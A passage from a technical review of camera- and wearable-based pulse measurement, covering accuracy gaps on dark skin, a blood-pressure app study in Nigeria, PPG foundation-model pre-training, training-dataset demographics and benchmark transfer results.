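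Lighting and head movements also change these values, often more than the pulse does. Older colour-based methods such as CHROM and POS combine the three colours in proportions that cancel much of this disturbance. The software then removes variations too slow or too fast to be a heartbeat and finds the strongest remaining rhythm. A rhythm of 1.2 cycles per second means 72 beats per minute. Neural networks learn these steps from videos with a known pulse. DeepPhys, for example, has one part that finds useful areas of skin and another that estimates the pulse from differences between successive frames.

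A camera's pulse signal is weaker than a contact sensor's. According to *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements*, one reason may be that nothing presses on the skin. Kamshilin and colleagues filmed skin through a sheet of glass and got a clearer pulse as they pressed the glass harder. The signal is weaker still on dark skin, which reflects less light. Suppose light skin gives an average pixel value of 150 out of 255 and the pulse changes it by 0.5%, or 0.75. If darker skin gives a value of 50, the same proportional change is only 0.25, and the camera's own noise doesn't fall in proportion.

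So a gap is plausible, and some published figures suggest it is large. Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi (2025), in *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets*, state that the average error of colour-based methods rises from 5.2 beats per minute in Fitzpatrick types I to III to 14.1 in types V and VI, and that the error of neural networks rises from 6.0 to 9.5. They attribute these figures to Dasari, Arul Prakash and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of biases in remote photoplethysmography methods*.

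Dasari and colleagues filmed 140 people in India and Sierra Leone with a phone for two minutes each, while a finger oximeter recorded their true pulse. They then compared 44 people from each country, using four colour-based methods and one neural network. They did not group people by Fitzpatrick skin type, so the paper has no results for each type.

| Method | Average error (beats per minute) | Standard deviation of the error |
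|---|---|---|
| CHROM | 6.4 too high | 14.2 |
| POS | 9.6 too low | 14.1 |
| Bounded Kalman filter | 0.7 too low | 7.0 |
| Spherical Mean | 14.9 too low | 7.5 |
| DeepPhys (neural network) | 14.1 too high | 12.2 |

Dasari and colleagues conclude that the five methods agree with the oximeter to within about one beat per minute on average. They averaged the errors across methods, so a method that reads 15 beats too low offsets one that reads 14 too high.

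They also found no significant difference between the two countries, although the participants' skin colours clearly differed. But they compared each method's pulse rates between the countries, not its errors. A method that gave random values between 60 and 90 for everyone would pass this test. The study is therefore weak evidence that the gap is absent, and it doesn't support the figures that Bondarenko and colleagues attribute to it.

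Bondarenko and colleagues also describe a meta-analysis by Nowara and colleagues (2020), in which the average error was 4.2 beats per minute for skin types I to V and 13.6 for type VI. If that is right, accuracy falls mainly in the darkest skin. This part of Bondarenko and colleagues' summary may also be unreliable, because they appear to mistake CHROM, a method, for a dataset. Camera readings are probably less accurate for type VI skin than for lighter skin, but the size of the gap is uncertain, and there is no sound basis for saying how much neural networks reduce it.

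Bondarenko and colleagues audited 100 studies. Three public video datasets of mostly White people, UBFC-rPPG, PURE and COHFACE, appeared in 26%, 17% and 11% of the studies, respectively. BP4D+, one of the few datasets with Hispanic, Black and Asian participants, appeared in fewer than 5%. The popular datasets are also small. UBFC-rPPG has 42 people, and by one published estimate about 5% of them, or two people, have dark skin.

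Most datasets don't record skin tone, so Bondarenko and colleagues inferred it from ethnic labels, which is a rough method. Two of them also rated the people in PURE on the Monk scale to check how well observers agree, and their scores never differed by more than one shade. But PURE has only ten people, and one rater gave them all the same score. The broad finding that the datasets lack diversity is still credible, because no reasonable way of sorting ten or 42 mostly White people by skin tone would make a dataset diverse. Developers could therefore easily overlook a failure in dark skin, though the finding doesn't show that any particular method fails.

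### Blood pressure from a camera in Nigeria

Some apps also estimate blood pressure from the face. According to *Beyond the Cuff*, a 2026 review, one approach measures how much later the pulse wave reaches one part of the face than another, and another trains a neural network to convert the pulse signal directly into a blood pressure estimate.

Dasa and Davies (2026), in *Skin tone and diagnostic equity in contactless blood pressure screening*, tested one such app, Lifelight, in three hospitals in Kebbi State, Nigeria. They enrolled 306 adults, all with type V or VI skin. Each participant faced a tablet camera for 40 seconds, with up to three attempts, and staff measured their blood pressure with an arm cuff before and after.

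The app gave a reading for 249 people, and its systolic readings were off by an average of 15.4 mmHg. It identified two of the 52 people with high systolic pressure and six of the 60 with high diastolic pressure. It rarely reported high systolic pressure in people who didn't have it, and its systolic overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out on average. An app that gave nearly everyone a similar, normal value would produce the same pattern. The patients couldn't easily tell that the readings were inaccurate, and 70% of them rated the app's accuracy at least four out of five. Dasa and Davies conclude that a normal reading from the app must never replace a cuff measurement.

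This is strong evidence against using that version of the app for screening in these hospitals. It is much weaker evidence that the app's accuracy differs by skin tone, because the study included nobody with lighter skin. The app might have missed most cases in lighter-skinned people too. Earlier evaluations reported good overall accuracy, but they included very few dark-skinned participants and took place in different conditions.

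The comparison within the study doesn't settle whether skin type affects detection either. The app detected two of the 31 cases of high systolic pressure in people with type V skin and none of the 21 in people with type VI. If skin type made no difference and the two detections fell at random among the 52 cases, both would be in the type V group 35% of the time.

### When the device gives no reading

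The Nigerian study did find that the app failed to give any reading much more often for people with type VI skin (31%) than for those with type V (9%). The usual accuracy figures leave these people out. A device that shows a value only when the signal is good can therefore look equally accurate in two groups even if it fails to give a reading much more often in one of them.

For a screening test, the correction is simple:

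$$\text{share of all cases detected} = \text{share of cases with a reading} \times \text{sensitivity among those readings}.$$

If an app detected 80% of cases in both groups when it gave a reading, the published gap would be zero. But with the failure rates from Nigeria, it would detect 73% of all cases in people with type V skin and 55% in people with type VI.

Pigment may not have caused all the Nigerian failures. The app sends data over the internet, and it failed for everyone at the one rural hospital. Dasa and Davies didn't adjust the comparison of skin types for hospital or connection speed, so if the mix of skin types varied between hospitals, that could explain part of the difference in failure rates between skin types. Blood pressure and facial tribal markings made no clear difference to the failure rate.

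The Aurora BP experiment has a similar pattern, which doesn't appear in its accuracy figures. Before training, Aston discarded recordings in which successive pulse waves differed too much. The counts before and after this step show what share of recordings was lost for each skin type.

| Fitzpatrick type | People | Recordings | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 311 | 5,289 | 6% |
| II | 294 | 7,072 | 14% |
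| III | 138 | 3,972 | 16% |
| IV | 44 | 1,212 | 19% |
| V | 28 | 679 | 33% |
| VI | 8 | 210 | 50% |

For skin type VI, the first classifier was right on 48 of the 106 recordings that remained, or 45%. Counting the discarded recordings as failures lowers its accuracy to 48 of 210, or 23%. The same adjustment for type I lowers accuracy only from 68% to about 65%, so the gap between the two types grows from 23 points to roughly 42.

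The steady rise from type I to type VI seems unlikely to be chance, but the type VI figure is based on eight people, and a loose sensor or an irregular heartbeat in a few of them could change it a lot. The result also depends on the filter. Aston's quality measure agreed poorly with the rating supplied with the dataset, so another filter might discard different recordings.

Watches can hide errors in the same way, since some skip a reading when the signal is poor. In the study by Kostrna and colleagues, four people with type V skin each wore four watches, which could have produced 16 sets of results, but the analysis includes 11, or 69%. The shares for types III and IV were 85% and 84%. One failed session could explain most of this difference, and faulty equipment is as likely a cause as skin tone. A breakdown of missing results by watch, cause and skin type would help separate these explanations.

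## What pre-training learns and whose recordings it uses

Pre-training can teach a network to ignore noise, so a weak or noisy pulse signal doesn't necessarily make the model less accurate. But the network may also learn to ignore information a doctor would want. The information it keeps depends on the training task and on the people whose recordings it learned from.

### Filling in and continuing the wave

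Take a ten-second pulse wave from someone whose heart beats 75 times a minute. Lee, Tanade and colleagues (2025), in *HiMAE*, describe a small Samsung model that learns by filling in hidden parts of such waves. At 100 measurements a second, the wave is a list of 1,000 numbers, which they cut into 200 patches of five. They hide 160 of the patches. Each heartbeat spans 16 patches, so only about three per beat stay visible. The network fills in the missing numbers, and its training loss is the average squared error over the set $H$ of 800 hidden ones:

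$$L = \frac{1}{800}\sum_{t \in H} (\hat{x}_t - x_t)^2.$$

With only three parts of each beat visible, the network has to infer the rhythm and use the other beats to fill in the missing shape. Random noise at a hidden point can't be predicted from the visible signal, so the best guess leaves it out. Small details also have little effect on training because the errors are squared. An error of 0.5 at the main peak adds 0.25 to the sum, while an error of 0.1 in a minor dip adds 0.01. In some rounds, Lee and colleagues instead hide continuous stretches to imitate a watch losing contact with the skin. Gu and colleagues also used masking to pre-train their model of ECG and PPG.

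A network can instead learn to continue the wave, much as language models learn to continue text. *GPT-PPG* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) did this with 30-second strips cut into one-second patches. The network predicts the first patch from a learned starting signal and each later patch from all the patches before it. At 75 beats a minute, each patch holds one and a quarter beats, so the network has to keep track of where in a beat each patch begins.

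Chen and colleagues first used squared error here too, but the network learned to output about 0.5, the middle of the scaled range, whatever the wave looked like. They then had it predict a centre $\mu$ and a spread $b$ for each value $x$. Apart from a term that the prediction can't change, the new loss is

$$\frac{|\operatorname{logit}(x) - \mu|}{b} + \log(2b), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x) = \log\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

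A larger spread makes errors cheaper but raises the second term, so the loss is lowest when the spread matches the typical error.

Both teams rescale the waves before training, to between −1 and 1 for HiMAE and between 0 and 1 for GPT-PPG. This removes the absolute brightness and the height of the pulse, which skin pigment affects most directly. But rescaling a weak pulse also enlarges its noise. Noise 1 unit high is a tenth the height of a 10-unit pulse and half the height of a 2-unit pulse, and rescaling does not change these ratios.

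### Choosing which signals should match

Contrastive learning doesn't reconstruct anything. The network turns each wave into an embedding, and training pulls together the embeddings of waves that should match and pushes the others apart. Pillai, Spathis and colleagues (2025), in *PAPAGEI*, a set of PPG models from Nokia Bell Labs, use a standard form of the loss for a wave $i$ and its match $j$:

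$$\ell(i,j) = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of wave $i$, and $\text{sim}$ measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, up to a maximum of 1. The sum runs over every other wave in the batch, including the match. The temperature $\tau$ controls how heavily the loss penalises similarity to waves that aren't the match but have close embeddings. Suppose our ten-second wave has a similarity of 0.8 to its match and 0.2 and 0.1 to two other waves. With $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is 0.44. If the first of those other waves also had a similarity of 0.8, the loss would rise to 0.81, and training would push its embedding away from ours.

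The formula doesn't say which waves should match. That choice largely decides what the network has a reason to keep.

The simplest match is a distorted copy of the same waveform, for example with added noise or a different crop. The network learns to ignore those distortions but can keep everything else, including details found only in those ten seconds.

Training on pairs of recordings from the same person encourages the network to keep features that are stable in that person but differ between people, such as arterial stiffness and possibly the fit of a strap or a quirk of one hospital's equipment. It gives less encouragement to keep posture or momentary heart rate. Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals*, trained Apple's PPG and ECG models this way and found that same-person pairs gave embeddings that predicted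 traits and illnesses better than same-wave pairs did. *BCG-FM* (2026), which uses a bed sensor to record the body's tiny movements with each heartbeat, takes its pairs from different nights up to 90 days apart. Cues that last only one night, such as how someone was lying, therefore don't help the network match the recordings.

PaPaGei's main version matches waves of similar shape, even when they come from different people. For each wave, Pillai and colleagues divide the average height after the main peak by the average height before it, sort the results into eight bins, and treat waves in the same bin as matches. This favors features of the pulse shape related to blood-vessel resistance over features that identify the person. But waves from a healthy person and a sick one can fall in the same bin, and training then makes the network represent them more similarly. Two extra tasks, predicting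 another shape ratio and a measure of signal quality, make the network keep more detail.

A recording can also be matched with one from another sensor. *AnyPPG* (2025) aligns PPG with ECG, which favours what the two signals share, such as the rhythm, over what only the optical sensor picks up. *A robust PPG foundation model using multimodal physiological supervision* uses the accompanying ECG and breathing signals only to choose the pairs. A noisy pulse wave can stay in the training set because the other signals help identify its match.

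These pressures on the network don't guarantee what it will drop. When Pillai and colleagues trained both versions on the same data, the same-person version estimated heart rate during daily activities slightly better than the same-shape version (an average error of 10.9 beats per minute against 11.5), even though, by the argument above, same-person pairs should weaken information about momentary heart rate.

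### The people in the training data

A 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine* lists what the main public datasets record about their participants. The table combines the review's entries with details from papers on the models. "Not listed" means the dataset's description doesn't mention the item.

| Source | Country and setting | Device | People | Sex and age | Race or ethnicity | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
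| MIMIC-III waveforms | US, intensive care | Bedside monitor | 30,000, of whom 10,300 have linked records | In linked records | In linked records | Not listed |
| VitalDB | South Korea, surgery | Operating-room monitor | 6,100 | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| MESA sleep study | US, overnight sleep recordings | Finger sensor, ECG | About 2,000 | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| UCSF data (GPT-PPG) | US, intensive care | Bedside monitor | Over 24,100 | Health records linked | Health records linked | Not listed |
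| Apple Heart and Movement Study | US, daily life | Apple Watch | About 141,000 | Self-reported | Self-reported | Not listed |
| Samsung studies (HiMAE) | US, Brazil, Bangladesh and South Korea, daily life | Seven wearables | 47,644 | Not available | Not available | Not available |
| Harvard-Emory ECG database | US, hospital | 12-lead ECG | 2.1 million | Yes | Yes | Not listed |

The review's catalogue includes 14 datasets with PPG, counting small ones used only for testing. Three of them list race, and only PPG-DaLiA, which has 15 wearers, lists skin type. This gap matters more for PPG models than for ECG models, because PPG sends light through the skin and ECG electrodes don't. Without skin-tone data, nobody can say how many dark-skinned people the PPG models learned from.

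Samsung's data have the largest gap in demographic information. Lee and colleagues state in an appendix that none was available for the participants. They tried to limit bias by drawing on several devices and four countries, and they describe the data as capturing broad demographic variability. The four countries probably do bring in a wide range of people, but without even age or sex, nobody can check which groups are scarce.

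Datasets with similar hours of recordings can come from very different numbers of people. PaPaGei's training set has 57,641 hours from 13,517 people, while the Pulse-PPG set of Saha and colleagues has about 55,000 hours from 120 people. Samsung's has about 80,000 hours from 47,644 people. A group that makes up 5% of participants would have about 2,400 members in Samsung's data and six in Pulse-PPG's.

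Pillai and colleagues argue that the number of hours recorded matters more than the number of people. They trained PaPaGei on each of its three sources separately, and the version trained on MESA, which had the fewest people but the most segments, did best overall. However, MESA had only slightly more segments than MIMIC-III (7.3 million versus 7.2 million), and its recordings came from sleeping volunteers instead of intensive-care patients, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered. The results are also averaged over everyone tested, so they don't show that more hours from the same people help a group with few members.

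Most people in PaPaGei's three pre-training datasets were middle-aged or older. Most of the VitalDB patients were between 50 and 70, most of the MIMIC-III patients were at least 60, and most MESA participants were between 60 and 80. In all three datasets, the pulse was measured at the finger. A young person wearing a watch differs from most of these people in both age and where the pulse is measured.

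Filtering further changes the mix of patients. Pillai and colleagues started with 10,282 MIMIC-III patients and kept the 5,596 who had at least a minute of usable PPG and passed the other cleaning steps. *Physiology-Aware Masked Cross-Modal Reconstruction for Biosignal Representation Learning* (2026) required simultaneous ECG and PPG and kept about 2,400 patients from the same collection. In Aston's blood-pressure experiment, the quality filter discarded a much larger share of recordings from people with dark skin than from people with light skin. If the filters used before pre-training behave similarly, dark-skinned patients make up a smaller share of the training data than of the hospital's patients. MIMIC-III records race, so researchers could partly test this by comparing the racial makeup of the patients before and after filtering.

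Developers usually change both the training task and the data, so it is also hard to tell which one makes a model do well. *Wavelet-Driven Masked Multiscale Reconstruction for PPG Foundation Models* (2026) addresses this by retraining PaPaGei's network, with its original task, on the same smartwatch recordings as the new model. More comparisons like this would show whether a broader mix of people helps by itself.

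### How many models outsiders can check

The *npj Digital Medicine* review searched for pre-trained ECG and PPG models in July 2025. It required public code and weights (the trained network's parameters), a test on at least one independent dataset, and more than one type of task. It excluded 37 ECG models, of which 31 lacked public code or weights and 16 lacked external validation. It also excluded 20 PPG models, of which 16 lacked public code or weights and 7 lacked external validation. Many models failed several criteria, and six appear on both the ECG and PPG exclusion lists.

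The review excluded Apple's models, which lacked public weights and a test on outside data, and GPT-PPG, which lacked public weights. These models aren't necessarily poor, but outside researchers can't run them to measure their accuracy, overall or for any group. Even among the 16 papers the review included, only two reported any analysis of fairness between groups, and the reviewers called one of these limited.

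### What an embedding reveals about a person

Networks pre-trained without age or sex labels still produce embeddings that contain information about both. A frozen probe identified participants' sex with 97% accuracy from Apple's PPG embeddings and 89% from its ECG embeddings. PaPaGei's embeddings predicted sex with 79% accuracy and age with an average error of 7.8 years. Pillai and colleagues attribute part of Apple's advantage to its same-person pairs, which is plausible because age and sex are stable traits. But their figures can't all be right, because the 25-point advantage they report for sex would put Apple's accuracy at 104%.

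The embeddings also predict habits and illnesses. Abbaspourazad and colleagues compared them with a baseline that used only demographic information and heart rate. The table gives AUROCs for some of the conditions, all of them self-reported.

| Trait or condition | PPG embeddings | ECG embeddings | Demographics and heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Taking antidepressants | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
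| Diabetes | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| High blood pressure | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Arthritis | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Cancer | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Abbaspourazad and colleagues take the higher PPG scores as a sign that the network doesn't just infer age and sex and predict illness from them. The argument is strong for smoking and antidepressants but weak for cancer and arthritis, where the embeddings do no better than the baseline and the probe may be relying mostly on age.

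The ECG results also show that recordings that are easier to match to a person aren't necessarily better for predicting illness. Apple's network matched two ECGs from one person more easily than two PPG recordings, yet the PPG embeddings predicted most conditions better. The larger PPG dataset doesn't explain this, because PPG still performed better when the researchers cut its training set to about the size of the ECG one.

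A model can encode a trait such as sex and still be equally accurate for everyone, so encoding alone doesn't show bias. A probe for diabetes can give no weight to the part of the embedding that reveals sex, or can use it to correct for a real difference between men's and women's pulse waves. Whether the trait biases predictions depends on how it correlates with the labels. Similarly, the recording reference misled Mussabayeva and colleagues' EEG classifier only when it had correlated with the diagnosis in training.

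The absence of a trait also doesn't prove that accuracy is equal. In the earlier oximeter example, if half of each group has low oxygen, the reading predicts a person's group with an AUROC of only 0.64, yet the alarm misses more than three times as many low-oxygen cases in group B as in group A. Researchers have to compare the errors in each group directly to find out whether accuracy is equal.

Removing a trait also removes medically useful information if the same part of the signal carries both the trait and signs of illness. Arteries stiffen with age, and stiff arteries are a health risk. If a measure of stiffness has a correlation of 0.8 with age, removing everything in it that varies linearly with age discards 64% of its variance. A 50-year-old with unusually stiff arteries would still stand out from other 50-year-olds, but the measure would no longer show that most 80-year-olds have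 stiffer arteries than most 30-year-olds. *BCG-FM* describes later work at Apple in which Miller and colleagues used recordings from 213,000 people to develop PpgAge, a health marker based on the age information that such a removal would delete. Pillai and colleagues' predictions improved when they gave their probes each person's age and sex alongside the PaPaGei embeddings.

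## Transfer of pulse-wave models between hospitals, watches and phones

In most published tests of PPG models on new devices, researchers refit a probe or the whole model to the new device before measuring the model's accuracy. Few have tested whether a finished heart-rate or blood-pressure estimator still works on a new device without refitting.

### What changes between a finger clip, a watch and a phone

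The sampling rate is the easiest difference to correct. The bedside monitors used for the MIMIC-III hospital dataset record 125 values a second, the watches used for Pulse-PPG record 50, and a phone camera usually records about 30. At 75 beats a minute, one heartbeat fills 100 values on the monitor, 40 on the watch and 24 on the phone. If a network that expects 125 values a second received the watch signal without resampling, each beat would seem to last 0.32 seconds, giving a heart rate of 188 beats a minute.

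Developers avoid this by resampling every signal to one rate. That corrects the timing but can't restore detail. If the pulse takes 0.12 seconds to rise to its peak, the monitor captures the rise in 15 values and the phone in about four. Four values are enough to count beats but perhaps not to measure the features of pulse shape that blood-pressure models use.

Movement is harder to correct. The filter in *AnyPPG*, for example, keeps variations between 0.5 and 8 cycles a second, which covers the heartbeat and most of its shape. But someone walking at 110 steps a minute shakes a watch 1.8 times a second, which is inside that range, so the filter can't separate the steps from a heart beating 110 times a minute. This problem is rare in patients lying in bed. Phone users usually hold still too, but they press a finger against the lens, and the pressure varies from one recording to the next.

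Hospital clips also use different light from most watches, red and infrared instead of green. In *A robust PPG foundation model using multimodal physiological supervision*, Geenjaar and colleagues (2026) compared the colours on WildPPG, a dataset of people wearing sensors in daily life. They trained a separate probe for each colour, so this was a retrained test. Their model's average heart-rate error was 7.6 beats per minute with green light, 9.8 with infrared and 10.8 with red. The model was pre-trained only on hospital recordings, yet it did best with green, which hospital clips don't use. A clear pulse during movement seems to matter more than matching the colour used in pre-training. All the models they compared did best with sensors on the head.

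### Pre-training on hospital or watch recordings

To test whether Pulse-PPG benefits from training on recordings from daily life rather than from hospital, Saha and colleagues pre-trained the same network by the same method on 151,738 five-minute recordings from 18,210 MIMIC-III patients. They froze both versions and fitted probes for 11 tasks. Nine were retrained tests. The other two, recognising stress and movement in daily life, were same-source tests for the watch version, because they used data from the study that supplied its pre-training data.

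The watch version did better on ten tasks. On the 15-person PPG-DaLiA dataset, its heart-rate error was 8.9 beats per minute, compared with 18.6 for the hospital version and 19.3 for guessing the average. The watch version also did better on finger recordings of resting people. Its AUROC for hypertension was 0.80, compared with 0.69 for the hospital version, and its systolic blood pressure error was 13.6 mmHg, compared with 14.6. The exception was disturbed sleep, where neither version did much better than guessing.

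Saha and colleagues also retrained PaPaGei on the watch recordings and compared it with the released version. The heart-rate error on PPG-DaLiA fell from 19.2 to 11.4. But the retrained version did better on only six of the 11 tasks, and it was worse at estimating blood pressure.

Watch recordings therefore seem to help with heart rate from a moving wrist, but how much is uncertain. The MIMIC-III recordings had 100 values a second and the test signals had 50, and Saha and colleagues don't say whether they converted them to the same rate. If they didn't, a heartbeat in the tests had half as many values as an equally long one in the recordings the hospital version learned from.

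Hospital data also looks better in other groups' results. The table gives average heart-rate errors on PPG-DaLiA in beats per minute, all from retrained tests with a frozen probe.

| Model | Pre-training recordings | Saha and colleagues | Geenjaar and colleagues | *AnyPPG* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse-PPG | Watches | 8.9 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| Pulse-PPG, retrained | Hospital | 18.6 | – | – |
| PaPaGei, main version | Hospital and sleep studies | 19.2 | 15.1 | 12.9 |
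| PaPaGei, retrained | Watches | 11.4 | – | – |
| Geenjaar and colleagues' model | Hospital | – | 7.8 | – |
| AnyPPG | Hospital and sleep studies | – | – | 9.3 |
| AnyPPG's network, trained without ECG | Hospital and sleep studies | – | – | 9.4 |

The released PaPaGei model's error ranges from 12.9 to 19.2 depending on who tested it, so figures from different columns are not comparable. Within each of the last two columns, models pre-trained without watch recordings beat Pulse-PPG, so pre-training on watch data is evidently not necessary for a good result on a watch.

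### Two newer models trained on hospital signals

Geenjaar and colleagues chose MIMIC-III because they wanted hospital recordings with realistic noise. Its intensive-care patients can move their arms, whereas the people in the two other large collections used for PaPaGei were asleep or under anaesthesia. The researchers kept about 20 million ten-second pulse-wave (PPG) recordings from 4,998 patients without filtering them, because the accompanying ECG and breathing signals guided the choice of training pairs, though the finished model needs only PPG.

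In retrained tests with frozen probes, the model beat PaPaGei and Pulse-PPG on 14 of 15 tasks. The gains were large for heart rate and small for blood pressure. Its systolic error was 13.2 mmHg on one dataset, against 14.0 for Pulse-PPG, and 15.9 on another, where Pulse-PPG did slightly better at 15.7. The gains seem to come from the training method, because the same network did worse on every task except diastolic pressure when the researchers trained it on the same recordings with PaPaGei's method. Five of the seven authors work for Dolby Laboratories, which is leading the model's development.

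AnyPPG, by Nie, Fang and colleagues (2026), uses a larger collection, with 109,909 hours of simultaneous PPG and ECG from 58,796 people. The collection is less varied than its size suggests, because 72% of the hours come from the emergency-department dataset MC-MED. The PPG network learned to produce embeddings that match those of an existing ECG model for the same ten seconds. In a test on new people from the same sources as the training data, it picked the right ECG out of 512 candidates 76% of the time.

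Nie and colleagues then ran retrained tests with frozen probes on 15 tasks. AnyPPG had the best result on 13, including four ties at the reported precision. To measure what ECG guidance added, they also trained the same network on the same pulse waves without it. The guidance made almost no difference on PPG-DaLiA (an error of 9.3 beats per minute against 9.4), but on phone recordings from the BUT PPG dataset it lowered the error from 7.6 to 5.5.

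The phone result is promising, but the dataset has only 50 people, so an 80:20 split leaves about ten for testing, and the same split of PPG-DaLiA leaves three. The published 95% interval for AnyPPG's error on PPG-DaLiA runs from 8.9 to 9.6, which is far too narrow for three people, so the calculation probably treats every ten-second segment as independent.

Nie and colleagues also fine-tuned AnyPPG to recognise 1,468 diagnoses. The AUROC was at least 0.70 for 307 of them, including dementia (0.81) and chronic kidney failure (0.75). This was a same-source test, since the 15,759 test patients also came from MC-MED, though none had contributed to pre-training. The model beat a predictor based only on age, sex and race for 57% of the diagnoses, but had no advantage for the other 43%.

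### The Emory benchmark

Kataria and colleagues, led from Emory University, ran the broadest comparison of PPG models. In the first stage, they tested eight pre-trained models on 23 tasks. Four had been trained on PPG, and four were general time-series models trained on data such as web traffic and electricity use. For each task, the team also tried eight simpler methods, ranging from linear regression on 37 hand-made features of the wave to small networks trained from scratch, and kept the one that did best on validation data.

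The benchmark fine-tuned every pre-trained model on labelled recordings from each dataset. It then tested the model on other recordings from the same dataset, except in a task about identifying people. Most combinations of model and task are therefore retrained tests. A few are same-source tests, because PaPaGei was pre-trained partly on MIMIC-III, and GPT-PPG on data from one of the hospitals in the benchmark.

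PPG models performed best on 10 of the 23 tasks, general models on 7.5 and simpler methods on 5.5, with ties shared. Pulse-PPG accounted for eight of those 10. The table shows the tasks with large differences. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and higher is better. The other figures are average errors.

| Task and dataset | Best PPG model | Best general model | Simpler method |
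|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, Stanford (F1, %) | 93.9 | 87.8 | 86.5 |
| Heart rate, PPG-DaLiA (beats/min) | 5.9 | 9.0 | 24.3 |
| Heart rate, WESAD (beats/min) | 9.9 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Breathing rate, MIMIC-III (breaths/min) | 4.24 | 4.17 | 4.15 |
| Systolic pressure, PPG-BP (mmHg) | 15.31 | 15.36 | 15.27 |
| Systolic pressure, Aurora with stethoscope readings (mmHg) | 13.77 | 13.25 | 13.01 |
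| HbA1c, a long-term blood-sugar measure (percentage points) | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.31 |

PPG-specific training clearly helped with atrial fibrillation and with heart rate on a moving wrist, both of which depend on the timing of beats. But the gap on PPG-DaLiA is exaggerated, because the simpler method used for comparison had an error of 24.3 beats per minute, while a basic program that measures the time between peaks had an error of 16.8 on the same dataset.

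Most of the simpler methods' wins were too small to matter. On PPG-BP, for example, linear regression's advantage was 0.04 mmHg, with an uncertainty of more than 1 mmHg. Pre-training therefore brought no measurable benefit there, but the result doesn't show that linear regression is a better blood-pressure monitor. On the Aurora task, six of the eight pre-trained models had systolic errors between 13.77 and 13.88 mmHg. Such different models would produce nearly identical errors if each had learned to predict the same pressure for almost everyone.

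Kataria and colleagues also found that using a patient's last laboratory result as the prediction beat the pre-trained models on several blood-test tasks in stable patients. A PPG estimate of potassium is therefore most likely to be useful when there is no recent blood test or the patient's condition is changing, but no prospective study has yet shown that it helps in those cases.

The second stage expanded the benchmark to 51 tasks but compared only four model families, in 11 sizes in total. Two families were general (MOMENT and Chronos-2) and two were trained on PPG (GPT-PPG and MOMENT-PPG). This stage did not include Pulse-PPG, which had won the first. On the 45 numerical tasks, the PPG families had 24.7 wins to the general families' 20.3 when the models were frozen, but only 22.75 to 22.25 after fine-tuning. The general families won four of the six classification tasks when frozen and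 five after fine-tuning.

The frozen PPG models had the best result on 8 of 11 tasks involving oxygen saturation, heart rate or breathing rate, but on only about a quarter of the blood-chemistry tasks. Larger models were not reliably better. Among model families with three sizes, the largest was best in about a third of cases after fine-tuning, as expected from picking a size at random.

Kataria and colleagues fitted probes to a frozen MOMENT and to a copy of its network with random weights, and the probes predicted equally well from both. Even a random network turns different waves into different numbers, which a probe can use to make predictions. So a probe that beats guessing doesn't prove that pre-training has carried over. Pre-training on PPG did help, raising the share of variation that the probes explained by about 7 to 8 percentage points on tasks where prediction was possible at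 all.

The benchmark also tests how models fine-tuned on one dataset perform on another without further training. On classification tasks, GPT-PPG did best with an average score of 66.9%, followed by Chronos-2 with 64.6%, while MOMENT-PPG did worst. On numerical tasks, MOMENT-PPG did best and GPT-PPG did worst. Both were pre-trained on recordings from the same hospital, so the source of that data can't explain the difference. The numerical results are combined scores without units, so they rank the models but don't show how much error, in beats per minute or mmHg, moving to another dataset adds.

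### When the test includes familiar people

Blood pressure shows how a careless split between training and test data can make a model look accurate. Suppose people's average systolic pressures have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, and one person's readings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 6. For new people, always guessing the overall average gives a mean absolute error of

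$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{15^2 + 6^2} = 12.9 \text{ mmHg}.$$

If researchers shuffle all the recordings before splitting them, each person will have some in both the training and test sets. A network can then learn to identify people by their pulse waves and output their average pressures from training. Its error would be only $\sqrt{2/\pi} \times 6 = 4.8$ mmHg, even if it could not detect any change in pressure. For people who weren't in the training data, the error would return to about 12.9 mmHg.

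These networks can easily recognise people from their pulse. In the Emory benchmark, one general model identified which of 35 people a six-second recording came from 96% of the time. A blood-pressure test should use people who were not in the training data, unlike this identification task, which needs the same people in training and testing.

The UCI-BP blood-pressure dataset, like some other public datasets, doesn't identify the person behind each recording, so it can't be split by person. Nie and colleagues divided its recordings at random instead, so AnyPPG's result on it can't count as evidence about new patients. The systolic error was still 15.6 mmHg, which suggests that the linear probe, with its few hundred weights, did not memorise many people. Fine-tuning adjusts millions of parameters and would make memorising much easier.

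A personal calibration reading causes a related problem, though supplying one is perfectly legitimate. Many cuffless devices ask the user for an ordinary cuff measurement first. In the example, a device that simply repeated this first reading forever would have an error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \times 6\sqrt{2} = 6.8 \text{ mmHg}.$$

A calibrated device with an error of 6.5 mmHg therefore has half the error of guessing the average, but its sensor has reduced the error by only 0.3 mmHg compared with reusing the calibration cuff reading. The second comparison is the fair one, and it shows that PPG added almost nothing in Adewumi and Oladunni's experiment on the Aurora data.

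Personal data seem to help much more with heart rate. Geenjaar and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each wearer and tested it on other recordings from the same wearer, which is easier than any of the three standard transfer tests. On PPG-DaLiA, their model's error fell from 7.8 to 4.2 beats per minute, and Pulse-PPG's fell from 10.5 to 6.3. Pulse-PPG with personal data was more accurate than their newer model without it.

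Part of this improvement may be artificial. The personal results average five randomly chosen wearers, so they don't cover the same people as the standard test. Judging by the number of recordings, a new ten-second window also began about every two seconds, so neighbouring windows shared about eight seconds of signal. Unless the split between training and test data kept neighbouring windows together, the probes were tested partly on signals they had been trained on.

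### What limits transfer most

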